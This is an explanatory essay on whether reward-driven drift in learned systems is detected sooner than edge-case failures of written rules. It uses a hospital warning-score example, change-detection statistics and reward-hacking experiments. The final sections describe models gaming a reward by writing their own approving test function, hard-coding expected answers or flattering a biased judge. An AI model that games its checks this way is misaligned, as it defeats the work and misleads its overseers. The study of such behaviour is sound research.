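# Whether incentive-driven drift in learned systems shows itself earlier than failures of rule-based systems

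## What is being compared, and what "earlier" means

A *rule-based system* makes decisions by following rules or control code that people wrote. These systems include hand-coded controllers, such as a spacecraft's landing software, and expert systems, which *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) defines as programs meant to embody an expert's knowledge and ability in some domain. A *learned policy* is a rule of behaviour that no person wrote and that a system acquired from data or rewards.

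Training on a flawed measure can gradually move a learned policy away from what its owners want. Written rules can work for years and then fail on a case their writers never considered. Which fault people notice sooner depends a good deal on when one starts counting.

### One task, two systems

One example is deciding which hospital patients need a warning. British hospitals do this with written rules called the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2012. Staff record seven things about a patient, including breathing rate, oxygen saturation and heart rate, and add points for each one according to how far it is from normal. A total of 5 or more calls for a clinician's review, and a second threshold is set at 7.

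Under these rules, a missing reading counts as normal, according to the scoring table in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) as an emergency department predictor*. A patient who takes 26 breaths a minute (3 points), with an oxygen saturation of 94% (1 point) and a heart rate of 95 (1 point), scores 5, which is high enough that someone should come. If nobody counted the breaths, the same patient scores 2, and nothing on the chart looks wrong. This is an *edge case*, a rare input or combination of conditions that the rules do not provide for. The rules do cover missing readings in a sense, but not the case where the missing reading is the worst one. It is also a *silent failure*, a wrong or missing output that raises no error message.

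Critics of NEWS worried about a different gap, its scoring of patients with type II respiratory failure. These patients' lungs do not clear enough carbon dioxide, and clinicians aim for an oxygen saturation of only 88–92%. NEWS gives 3 points for a saturation of 91% or below and 2 more for extra oxygen, so a patient kept at 90% on oxygen, within the target range, scores 5 from these two items alone. Critics feared that staff would respond by giving still more oxygen, which can harm such patients. In December 2017 the College issued NEWS2, with a second oxygen scale on which 88–92% scores 0.

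It is unclear whether the new score fixed the fault. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* (Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues, 2019) compares how well the two versions identified patients who died within 24 hours, using 251,266 admissions to five hospitals. For patients with documented type II failure, the old score at a threshold of 5 flagged 90.7% of the readings that preceded a death, and the new one flagged 80.9%. The new score raised fewer false alarms in that group but was slightly worse overall at distinguishing readings that preceded a death from those that did not. *National early warning score (NEWS) and the new alternative SpO2 scale* describes conflicting findings from other studies of the new scale, and death within a day is not quite the harm that the critics had in mind. Still, reading the rule was not enough to establish how bad the fault was. That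 required an *independent measure*, a measure of the intended result that played no part in the system's training.

A learned policy could do the same job. In an invented example, a hospital trains a model on vital signs, retrains it every month, and scores it by the share of its warnings that a nurse acknowledges within ten minutes. That share is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a system is trained or judged on in place of what its owners want. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's engineering practice, advises teams to train on something easy to measure that stands in for the "true" objective.

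Nurses acknowledge a warning fastest when they are already at the bedside, so each retraining shifts warnings slightly towards patients whom staff are already watching. Other patients get fewer warnings, even as the acknowledgement rate rises. This is *incentive-driven drift*, a growing departure from the intended behaviour caused by training or updating on a proxy that rewards the departure. If the drift goes far enough, the policy gets acknowledgements for telling nurses what they already know. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. A policy can also hack its reward from the first day it runs, without drifting first.

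The hospital could watch for this in several ways. It could count cardiac arrests that happened without a warning, which would be an independent measure. It could replay the same 500 old patient records after each retraining and look for changed answers. A fixed probe like this is a *behavioural canary*, as is a small trial release watched for early signs of changed behaviour. The hospital could also run the same measurements on successive versions of the model and compare them, which is *version tracking*.

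### Changes that look like drift from outside

A ward manager sees only that the warnings have become less useful. Incentives may have nothing to do with it.

A system can also fail because the world has changed. *Concept drift* is a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, caused by the world and not by the system's reward. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) defines it more broadly, as any change in the joint distribution P(X,Y) of inputs X and outcomes Y. That includes a change only in which patients arrive, and Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler note that such changes do not always hurt predictions. Changes in the world affect rule-based systems too. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that advised physicians on bacterial infections, had no entry for the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which, McCarthy notes, researchers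 came to understand only after the program was finished.

Someone may also have changed the system on purpose. When a hospital moves from NEWS to NEWS2, some patients' scores change immediately. Teams deliberately change learned systems more often. Zinkevich describes teams that launched a new model at least once a quarter for years, sometimes with a retuned objective. Launching a model with a retuned objective is a deliberate update, though it may start a new drift afterwards.

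Faults in the serving infrastructure, the machinery that feeds data to a model and delivers its answers, are the easiest to mistake for incentive-driven drift. If a table of input data stops updating, Zinkevich writes, a machine-learning system adjusts and its behaviour decays gradually. At Google Play, the company's app store, one table was six months out of date, and refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. From outside, such a fault appears as a slow decline with no error message, but incentives play no part in it. Causes like this are probably the usual ones. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production* describes most of what goes wrong in large machine-learning systems as "basic, not subtle". *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, lists hidden feedback loops, data dependencies and changes in the external world as separate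 risks.

Replaying old records helps to tell these apart. If the model gives its old answers to old patients and does badly only on new ones, conditions have probably changed. If it gives the old answers when engineers run it by itself but different ones on the ward, they should check the software and data feeds around it. If its answers to old records have changed, the policy itself has changed, and the change log should show whether anyone intended that. In incentive-driven drift, nobody intended the change, and the answers have moved in the direction the proxy rewards.

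### Five dates

Five dates can describe the history of either fault. *Onset* is when the fault begins, whether or not anyone can see it. The *first trace in the data* is the earliest recorded decision or measurement that the fault altered. *Recognition* is when someone raises a justified alarm, and *correction* is when a fix goes into use. *Serious harm* can occur at any time after onset.

*Detection delay* is the time, or the number of decisions, from onset to a justified alarm. The alarm has to be justified because otherwise a monitor that rang constantly would have no delay. *Lead time* runs from the alarm to serious harm, and it is negative if the harm comes first. Counting in decisions matters for rare conditions. About 1% of the 6.2 million sets of vital signs that Pimentel and colleagues analysed came from patients with documented type II failure, so a fault confined to those patients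 could have appeared in only about one reading in a hundred. Statisticians have formulas for how much such rarity lengthens the delay.

For written rules, onset is the day the rules go into use, because the gap is already there and a careful reader could find it. The first patient who falls into the gap is the first trace rather than the onset. For a learned policy, onset is the first update that moves behaviour the wrong way. One could object that this favours learned policies by dating their onset later, since the flawed proxy was in place before that update, just as the flawed rule was in place before the first trace. The objection has some force and is a reason to look at more than one interval.

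The numbers below are invented, to show how the choice of interval can change the winner.

| | Learned policy that drifts | Written rules with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| First trace in the data | Day 30 | Day 1,500 |
| Recognition | Day 200 | Day 1,501 |
| Correction | Day 230 | Day 1,510 |
| Serious harm | Day 400, had nobody acted | Day 1,500 |
| Detection delay | 200 days | 1,501 days |
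| From first trace to recognition | 170 days | 1 day |
| Lead time | 200 days | −1 day |

Staff notice the drift sooner after onset than they notice the gap in the rules, and they still have 200 days to prevent harm. They notice the gap within a day of its first effect, but a day too late to protect the patient. The rules therefore do better if the measure is how quickly staff react to a first effect, but the drift is better for the patient because staff can act before the harm occurs.

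Some faults can also be found before the system is used. A reviewer with the printed NEWS table can spot how it treats missing readings before the first patient arrives, and in that case the rule-based failure is found earlier, whatever the other intervals might have been. Nobody can find drift before it happens, but a sceptical reviewer could still object to the proxy, and testers may catch drift that happens in training, before release.

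When a correction prevents a harm, there is no date of harm from which to measure lead time. Collections of real incidents therefore contain mostly cases in which the lead time was too short to be useful.

### Where the charge of brittleness comes from

The belief that rule-based systems fail at the limits of their intended scope goes back to criticism of expert systems in the 1980s. McCarthy called these systems "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations. His example was MYCIN, a production system, meaning a program made of rules that each carry out an action when a pattern matches the database. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy observed that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient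 would most likely die of cholera long before then. A year later, in *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) described brittleness when facing unforeseen problems as a limitation of large software generally, with expert systems as the recent example.

People were already making this charge when John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, published the chapter "Escaping Brittleness" in 1986. McCarthy wanted common sense in the program. Holland instead proposed a system that would learn its rules and keep learning them, because it would face "perpetual novelty" in its environment, a phrase that *A New Approach to Encoding Actions in Classifier Systems* quotes from the chapter. Forrest and Mitchell (2016), in a survey of Holland's work, regard the resulting "learning classifier system" as a forerunner of modern reinforcement learning.

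It works as follows. The system holds a population of if–then rules whose conditions are strings of 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit, so that 1#1 fits both 101 and 111. Rules that match the current situation bid for the right to act:

bid = β × specificity × strength

Specificity is the fraction of the condition that is not #, strength is the credit the rule has earned so far, and β is a constant well below 1. A winning rule transfers its bid to the rules that acted just before it, and a reward from outside goes to the rule that produced the last output. Credit therefore passes back to early moves that made a later reward possible. A genetic algorithm recombines strong rules into new ones. The resulting set of rules looks like an expert system, but it counts as a learned policy because no person wrote it.

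This remedy for brittleness had an incentive problem. The first system of the kind, which Holland built with Judith Reitman in 1978, rated rules by how accurately they predicted reward. Holland's 1980 redesign rated them by the credit they accumulated. Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, considers this perhaps the most significant change between the two, because it seems to have weakened the pressure for consistent behaviour. Bull and Kovacs, in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, explain that unless rules that act together share their reward, an incorrect rule with a higher average payoff can drive a correct one to extinction. Stewart Wilson's 1995 redesign went back to rating rules by accuracy. This is a small early case of a proxy (payoff) pulling a learner away from the intended result (correct rules).

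*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) finds that systems trained on large amounts of data are also brittle just outside their range of expertise.

### Three expectations

One expectation is that drift produces a series of small deviations, while an edge case gives no notice. Nobody seems to have defended the whole comparison in print, but each half has some support. *Brittle System Analysis*, by Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, borrows from materials science and equates brittle fracture with a "sudden steep decline in performance"; it calls systems without this behaviour ductile. The suddenness is an addition to McCarthy's use of the term, since his brittle program gives bad advice without any sign of trouble. Zinkevich describes gradual decay but draws the opposite conclusion from it, that slow decay lets a fault go unnoticed for months. Small deviations give warning only if somebody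 is watching a quantity that shows them. In the invented hospital, the proxy improves throughout, so watching it would give no warning.

A second expectation, which some writers do hold, is that rules fail visibly and traceably while learned systems fail silently. Zinkevich writes that silent failures are more common in machine learning than in other kinds of systems. *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter, opens by contrasting traditional software, which often fails "loudly" with a crash or an error, with a learned model that keeps producing wrong answers. On traceability, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says one strength of expert systems was that people could inspect their reasoning and query their conclusions.

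The evidence that rule-based systems fail visibly is weaker than people's confidence in the claim. MYCIN failed visibly when it answered "unrecognized response" to an unfamiliar bacterium, but it also prescribed tetracycline for cholera without any warning. *Robust AI* itself recounts the 1999 loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose hand-written software mistook the jolt of the unfolding legs for touchdown and shut off the engines without first giving an error message. The claim that rule-based systems are traceable is sounder, but it concerns a different interval. Being able to inspect a chain of rules shortens the time from recognizing a failure to correcting it, and it helps reviewers before launch. It does little to help people recognize a failure in service unless they already have a reason to check the rules.

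The remaining expectation is that the outcome depends on who measures what, not on the kind of system. No author seems to hold it outright. Zinkevich comes nearest, advising teams to design and record metrics before building any learned system and noting that tracking statistics of the data and sometimes inspecting it by hand reduces silent failures. Bayram and colleagues give a reason to take the idea seriously. The largest group of drift detectors follows a model's error rate, which requires the true outcomes to arrive quickly, and they do not always do so. A hospital that learns of a missed deterioration within a day can notice a fault that would stay hidden for months in a clinic that never hears from its patients again, whether the fault is in a scoring table or a trained model. McCarthy thought that MYCIN did reasonably well so long as its user had common sense and understood the program's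 limits. A physician who knows that cholera patients need treatment for the diarrhoea would see at once what was missing from the program's advice.

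## What statistics predicts about small shifts and rare triggers

Suppose auditors at the invented hospital check some of the model's decisions each day and mark each one good or bad. Normally 2% are bad. Then the true rate rises to 3% without the auditors knowing. They can conclude little from a single day's count, because with 100 audits a day, four bad decisions would not be unusual at either rate. They have to combine counts from several days, and they need a rule for when to raise the alarm.

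Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), the usual aim is to minimize the average detection delay while keeping the average time between false alarms above a chosen level.

### A running total of evidence

The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Each observation gets a score for how much better the new behaviour explains it than the old behaviour does. The score is a log-likelihood ratio:

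score = ln(probability under the new behaviour ÷ probability under the old behaviour)

A bad decision scores ln(0.03/0.02), or +0.405. A good decision scores ln(0.97/0.98), or −0.0103, so it takes about 40 good decisions to cancel one bad one. The auditors add up the scores as they go, but never let the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score)

They raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h. Without the floor at zero, three good years would push the total far below zero, and a later run of bad decisions would have to cancel that out before it could trigger an alarm.

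While the true rate is 2%, the total loses about 0.0019 per audit on average, so it stays near zero. At 3% it gains about 0.0022 per audit. This average gain is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new behaviour and the old, a measure of how easily data can tell them apart. For an old rate p₀ and a new rate p₁ it is

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the hospital will put up with. Let γ be the false-alarm interval, the average number of audits before an alarm when nothing has changed. If nothing has changed, likelihood ratios average 1, so very large ones have to be rare. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko (2015), in *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*, give the resulting guarantee: a threshold of h keeps false alarms at least e^h observations apart on average. Setting h to ln γ is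 therefore safe. After the change, the total has to climb to ln γ at D per audit, which gives

delay ≈ ln γ ÷ D

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that simple rules of this kind are the best possible in the limit of very rare false alarms. In that limit, no method has a worst-case average delay shorter than ln γ ÷ D by any fixed percentage. The worst case is a change that comes at the least convenient moment, after the least helpful run of data. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, report later proofs that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, and not only in the limit.

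Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with simulated noise whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th observation. The shift is too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected the shift sooner, but would also have set off a false alarm at observation 112.

### From 2% to 3%

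If the hospital allows one false alarm per 100,000 audited decisions, detection takes about 5,200 audits, which is the natural logarithm of 100,000 (about 11.5) divided by 0.0022. The same method would therefore take about five days to detect the fault at 1,000 audits a day, and about 260 days at 20 a day.

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 2.3 to the threshold, which lengthens the delay by only about 1,000 audits. The size of the shift matters much more, because for small shifts D shrinks roughly with the square of the shift. Detecting a rise from 2% to only 2.4% would take about 30,000 audits, even with a detector tuned for it. With scores tuned for 3%, the total would still fall on average at a true rate of 2.4%, so the alarm would be of almost no use.

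*Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (Ackerman, Raz and colleagues, 2021) lists this need to know both distributions in advance as a weakness of CUSUM. Practical detectors try to avoid it, but they still have trouble with small shifts. When Ackerman and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits without any 3s and then mixed 3s into its inputs, their test missed the drift when the share of 3s was small and detected it when the share was larger.

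The figure of 5,200 audits is a cautious estimate. It comes from a limit in which false alarms become arbitrarily rare, and the e^h guarantee is very loose at these rates. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko also give finer approximations. For the hospital's rates, these lower the threshold to about 5.2 and the average delay to about 1,900 audits, which is about two days at 1,000 audits a day and about three months at 20.

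Both figures assume that the auditors pick decisions at random and mark them correctly, and that one bad decision does not make another more likely. The last assumption is doubtful in a hospital, where one broken sensor can spoil an afternoon's readings. The resulting clusters of bad decisions would cause more false alarms than planned.

### A rate that climbs a little each day

Incentive-driven drift can be gradual. If the rate of bad decisions starts at 2% and rises by 0.01 percentage points a day, audits in the first week provide almost no evidence of a change, and each later week's audits provide more. This slope is invented, but researchers have recorded real ones in training experiments.

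Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extended the theory to changes that keep growing or shrinking after onset. To first order, the best achievable delay is the time at which the divergences, added up since onset, reach ln γ. For a small rise δ above the old rate,

D ≈ δ² ÷ (2p₀(1 − p₀))

On day t the rise is δ = st, where s is 0.0001 a day. With m audits a day, adding up the divergences (as an integral, for convenience) and setting the sum equal to ln γ gives

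m s² t³ ÷ (6p₀(1 − p₀)) = ln γ

t = cube root of [6p₀(1 − p₀) ln γ ÷ (m s²)]

With 1,000 audits a day, t is the cube root of about 135,000, so the alarm comes after about 51 days, when the rate of bad decisions has reached about 2.5%. With 100 audits a day, it comes after about 111 days, when the rate is 3.1%. With the exact divergence instead of the small-rise formula, the alarms come after about 52 and 115 days. The result also assumes a detector built for the right slope, although Liang and colleagues prove that a version that estimates the slope from the data does equally well in the limit.

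Because of the cube root, a tenfold cut in auditing only slightly more than doubles the delay, whereas for the sudden shift it multiplied the delay by ten. The increase is smaller because the signal keeps getting stronger while the auditors wait. But bad decisions accumulate during the extra time. With 1,000 audits a day, a drift ten times slower triggers the alarm after about 238 days, when the rate is only 2.24%. By then, the drift has caused about 280 extra bad decisions among those audited, compared with about 130 for the faster drift.

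A fault that fades is even harder to detect. Liang and colleagues show that their guarantee fails if the divergence after onset shrinks as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of observations, because the evidence then accumulates too slowly. A policy that drifts after one update and gradually recovers over the next few might therefore cause a period of bad decisions that no monitor of this kind would reliably confirm.

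### A flaw that one input in a million triggers

Now take a set of written rules that handles every input correctly except one in a million, in a hospital that makes 1,000 decisions a day. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, provide a simple model for this. The fault sits in the program from the start, inputs arrive at random, and each one has the same small chance p of triggering the fault. The probability of at least one failure in n inputs is

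1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the average wait for the first failure is 1/p inputs. Here that is a million decisions, or 1,000 days.

The actual wait could be very different from the average. The flaw has a 5% chance of appearing within 51 days, about how long the gradual drift took to set off an alarm. It also has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 1,000 days, and a 5% chance of not appearing in the first 3,000, more than eight years.

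Until the triggering input arrives, faulty rules produce the same outputs as flawless ones, so no analysis of the outputs can give a warning. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, attribute this to the discontinuity of software, which fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. An engineer can learn something about a beam's safety margin by loading it more heavily than it will ever be loaded in use, but most software has no such margin to measure.

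Once the failure happens, a single case can be enough to justify an alarm. If the old behaviour never produced this kind of failure, its probability under that behaviour was zero, so the log-likelihood ratio is infinite. A Shewhart chart, an older method that looks only at the latest observation, would then do as well as CUSUM, which adds up evidence across observations.

This works only if auditors can tell the failure apart from ordinary mistakes. If they count it as another bad decision in a system where 2% of decisions are already bad, the divergence is about 0.000000000026, and CUSUM would need about 450 billion audits to detect it. At 1,000 audits a day, that would take more than a million years.

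The time it takes to detect either kind of fault depends on how many decisions auditors check. The table gives average waits for a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day, using the first-order formulas for the shifts in rate and assuming that auditors recognise a rule failure when they see one.

| Fault | All 1,000 decisions checked | 20 checked a day |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions jump from 2% to 3% | 5 days | 260 days |
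| Bad decisions climb by 0.01 points a day | 51 days | about 200 days |
| Rules fail on one input in a million | 1,000 days | 137 years |
| Rules fail on one input in a hundred | less than a day | 5 days |

The figure of 137 years is probably too pessimistic for a dangerous flaw, since people tend to notice an injured patient without an audit. But they notice after the injury, so the lead time is zero or negative.

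The bottom row reverses the ranking. A flaw that one input in a hundred triggers causes about ten failures on the first day, and the chance of a clean first day is about 1 in 23,000. When every decision is checked, a recognisable rule failure is found sooner than the sudden shift if more than about one input in 5,200 triggers it. For the gradual drift, the threshold is about one in 51,000. A check finds an error only if it compares the output with something that would reveal it. For example, an incorrect NEWS score of 5 for a patient with type II respiratory failure looks the same as a correct one.

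This arithmetic is the same for learned and rule-based systems. A learned policy can also fail on one input in a million, and a change in the patient population can raise the error rate of fixed rules from 2% to 3%. The argument that drift is noticed sooner therefore assumes that learned systems tend to fail through small shifts in error rate and rule-based systems through rare triggers.

### What a clean record proves

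If a system passes every test before it goes into use, testers can estimate how often it might still fail with a statistical shortcut called the *rule of three*. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

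If the hospital replays its 500 old patient records and every answer is right, it can rule out a failure rate above about 0.6% on records of that kind. To rule out a rate above one in a million, it needs three million trials without an error, which is 3,000 days of normal use.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs and updates them on the evidence. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. Such an observer would need to watch a billion hours without failure before giving even odds of a billion more. Stronger prior beliefs can shorten the test, but they need their own evidence. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to expect a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test must already have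 more or less expected a million before the test began.

Butler and Finelli apply the same logic to a typical aircraft requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. This implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem, because common faults turn up first and those that remain are increasingly rare. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from the testing of a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with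 thousands of such faults could still fail regularly, each time in a way that nobody had seen before.

Systems that make few decisions take less time to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, showing that a system meets the one-in-a-billion requirement would take about 1.1 million years if it receives ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years if it receives one input a day. They add that someone also has to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the test.

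Cheaper computing has made this second difficulty more important. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their argument and accept that simulation now allows far longer tests. Confidence then depends more on whether the test set-up is trustworthy, including the *oracle*, the means of deciding which outputs are correct. For example, a computer could quickly run through every combination of NEWS scoring bands, but clinicians would still have to judge which totals were wrong. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set one numerical limit for all software.

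The rule of three also assumes that p stays the same, but retraining can change it. If the hospital retrains its model every month, each version makes about 30,000 decisions. Even a month without failures shows only that the version's failure rate is probably below one in 10,000, and by then the next version has replaced it. Results from earlier months help only to the extent that retraining left the relevant behaviour unchanged. Patched rules have a milder form of the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, and that running the program for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to become confident in a fix.

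### When the monitored number does not move

Now suppose the auditors can no longer recognise a bad decision and record only the number of warnings per shift, while the drifting policy sends the same number of warnings to different patients. Xie and colleagues note that the divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are identical. Here the old and new distributions of the recorded number are identical, so the divergence is zero and the predicted delay, ln γ divided by the divergence, is infinite. The monitor will still raise occasional alarms, but no more often than without the drift, and extra audits of the same number would not help detect it.

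If the change had come from the outside world, the one monitored number would stay the same only by bad luck. Incentives make it more likely to stay the same. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The usual, shorter form of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

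In the hospital, quick acknowledgements and useful warnings would go together at first, because nurses hurry to patients who are really ill. Retraining then tries many small changes to the policy, undoing those that lower the acknowledgement rate and keeping those that raise it, even if fewer patients get help as a result. Changes that don't affect the rate can build up by chance or come along with changes that raise it. Training therefore tends to remove harmful changes only if they lower the proxy, so an alarm for a falling acknowledgement rate would be looking for a drop that training tends to prevent.

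In that example the proxy rises, so the divergence is not zero. If acknowledgements went from 80% to 83%, a CUSUM set to catch a fall would keep returning to zero. A CUSUM set to catch a change in either direction would soon raise an alarm, but the staff would reasonably conclude that the model had improved. To recognise the fault, they would need a second measure that had got worse.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, so drift may still leave a trace in some measures. Training on acknowledgements puts no direct pressure on the number of cardiac arrests without a warning, or on the share of warnings that go to patients whom staff are already watching. Tracking more numbers like these delays detection only slightly. If ten monitors share the original allowance of one false alarm per 100,000 audits, each must average a million audits between false alarms. This raises ln γ from 11.5 to 13.8,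 so whichever monitor detects the drift takes about a fifth longer.

The advantage lasts as long as the numbers stay independent of the incentive. If the hospital starts choosing between versions of the model by how many arrests occurred without a warning, that count becomes part of the incentive. Selection will then favour versions that lower the recorded count, including any that do so by issuing vague warnings for nearly everyone.

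Nothing pushes a fixed set of rules towards whatever its monitors overlook. But the rules and the monitors can still miss the same problems, particularly when the same people design both. For example, a hospital that monitored only the recorded NEWS scores would overlook a patient whose breaths nobody had counted.

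## When reward hacking starts in training experiments, and what precedes it

The slope of 0.01 percentage points a day in the hospital example was invented, but training experiments provide real curves. Most of these experiments use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces a batch of answers at each step, a scorer rewards them, and an update makes the well-rewarded kinds of answer more likely. The experimenters also measure the intended result independently, so they can see when the proxy diverges from it and therefore when the drift began.

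### How gradual the slide is

Developers often train chatbots against a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes on too long. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, which served as proxies. They then trained a language model to score well on a proxy while tracking its score from the larger model, the "gold" score.

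The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. A smooth curve fits the gold score well:

gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

Here d is the distance the language model has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two), and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At x times that distance, a fraction x(1 − ln x) of the peak gain remains. Going 10% past the peak therefore loses about 0.5% of the gain, going 50% past it loses 11%, and going twice as far loses 39%. Without a penalty for moving away from the start, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so training 10%, 50% or 100% too long loses roughly the same shares of the gain.

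This kind of drift starts gradually. A team that stopped training slightly late would lose almost nothing, but it would struggle to tell the start of the decline from noise, and the proxy score would not show it. The same rise and fall also occurs in training methods that have no separate reward model, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). The usual explanation for the fall, given by Wang, Tian and colleagues in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), is that prolonged training pushes the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the scorer's own training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

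Other declines are abrupt. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway, and the proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short journeys. Small networks let the cars merge, but larger ones stopped them on the ramp, which kept the highway fast and left their passengers stuck. The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, four of which showed a sharp drop at a particular network size.

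These jumps occur between one trained network and the next larger one, not within a single training run. When Pan and colleagues varied the length of training for an Atari agent, the true reward first rose with the proxy and later declined, much as the gold score did. A company that replaces its model with a larger one could still see such a jump on the day of release, with nothing in the old model's record to suggest it.

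A newer experiment shows how fast hacking can spread within a run. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL, in which one language model judges another's answers against a list of criteria. They gave the judge a known bias:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer had a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words or phrases, a warm tone, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout. Wang and colleagues tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and health questions, always with a 4-billion-parameter model. They dated the start of hacking to the step when the biased reward had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers.

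Hacking took hold in six of the eight combinations. In five of these, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the fixed layout on instruction tasks, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring answers. Wang and colleagues think it spread slowly because the layout was hard to produce. When they asked for it directly, the model succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus did not speed up the spread.

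Steady training pressure can produce what looks like a sudden rise in reward hacking. Suppose each update adds the same amount to the log-odds of a hack, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that are hacks. Going from 0.1% to 1% then takes about as long as going from 1% to 10%, or from 10% to 50%. Someone who notices hacking only above 10% would see nothing for the first two-thirds of the time it takes to reach 50%, and then a surge. Real updates are less regular, and hacks are rewarded more often as they become more common, which would make the surge steeper.

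Drift therefore does produce a series of small deviations, as expected, but many of them occur while hacks are still so rare that only someone who can recognise a single hack would notice them.

### What sets the starting step

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) examines how predictable it is when reward hacking starts, using 325 training runs in which small language models learned to solve programming problems. In most of the runs, the instructions said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but did not show the function, so a model could write its own version that approved any solution. In the rest, a model could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the examples it had seen.

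Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. The fault itself begins well before that, with the first update in the wrong direction. By the time half the answers are hacks, anyone who knows what hacking looks like can easily detect it. The equivalent at the hospital would be a rise in recognisable bad decisions from 2% to 50%, which would take about nine audits to confirm.

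The halfway step varied widely between runs with identical settings. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times, where a recipe is a starting model, an order of problems and a set of training settings. They then split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five and used the median of one group to predict the median of the other. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the least predictable recipe.

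Some of this spread is probably luck, because training can reward a hack only after the model has produced one. If a model hacks once in 1,000 answers, the chance that a training step contains a hack is 23% with 256 answers and 64% with 1,024. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers per problem could make the halfway step come earlier.

What happens to a hack once it appears depends on the other answers. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem:

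advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training reinforces a hack most strongly on hard problems, where few honest solutions earn the same reward. In a group of 16 answers that includes one hack with full reward, the hack's advantage is nearly 4 if the other 15 fail, 1 if only seven of them solve the problem honestly, and zero if all 15 do, because every answer then has the same reward. This stronger reinforcement on hard problems may be why giving the model easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. In that order, the hard problems came late and close together, with few honest solutions to compete with the hacks.

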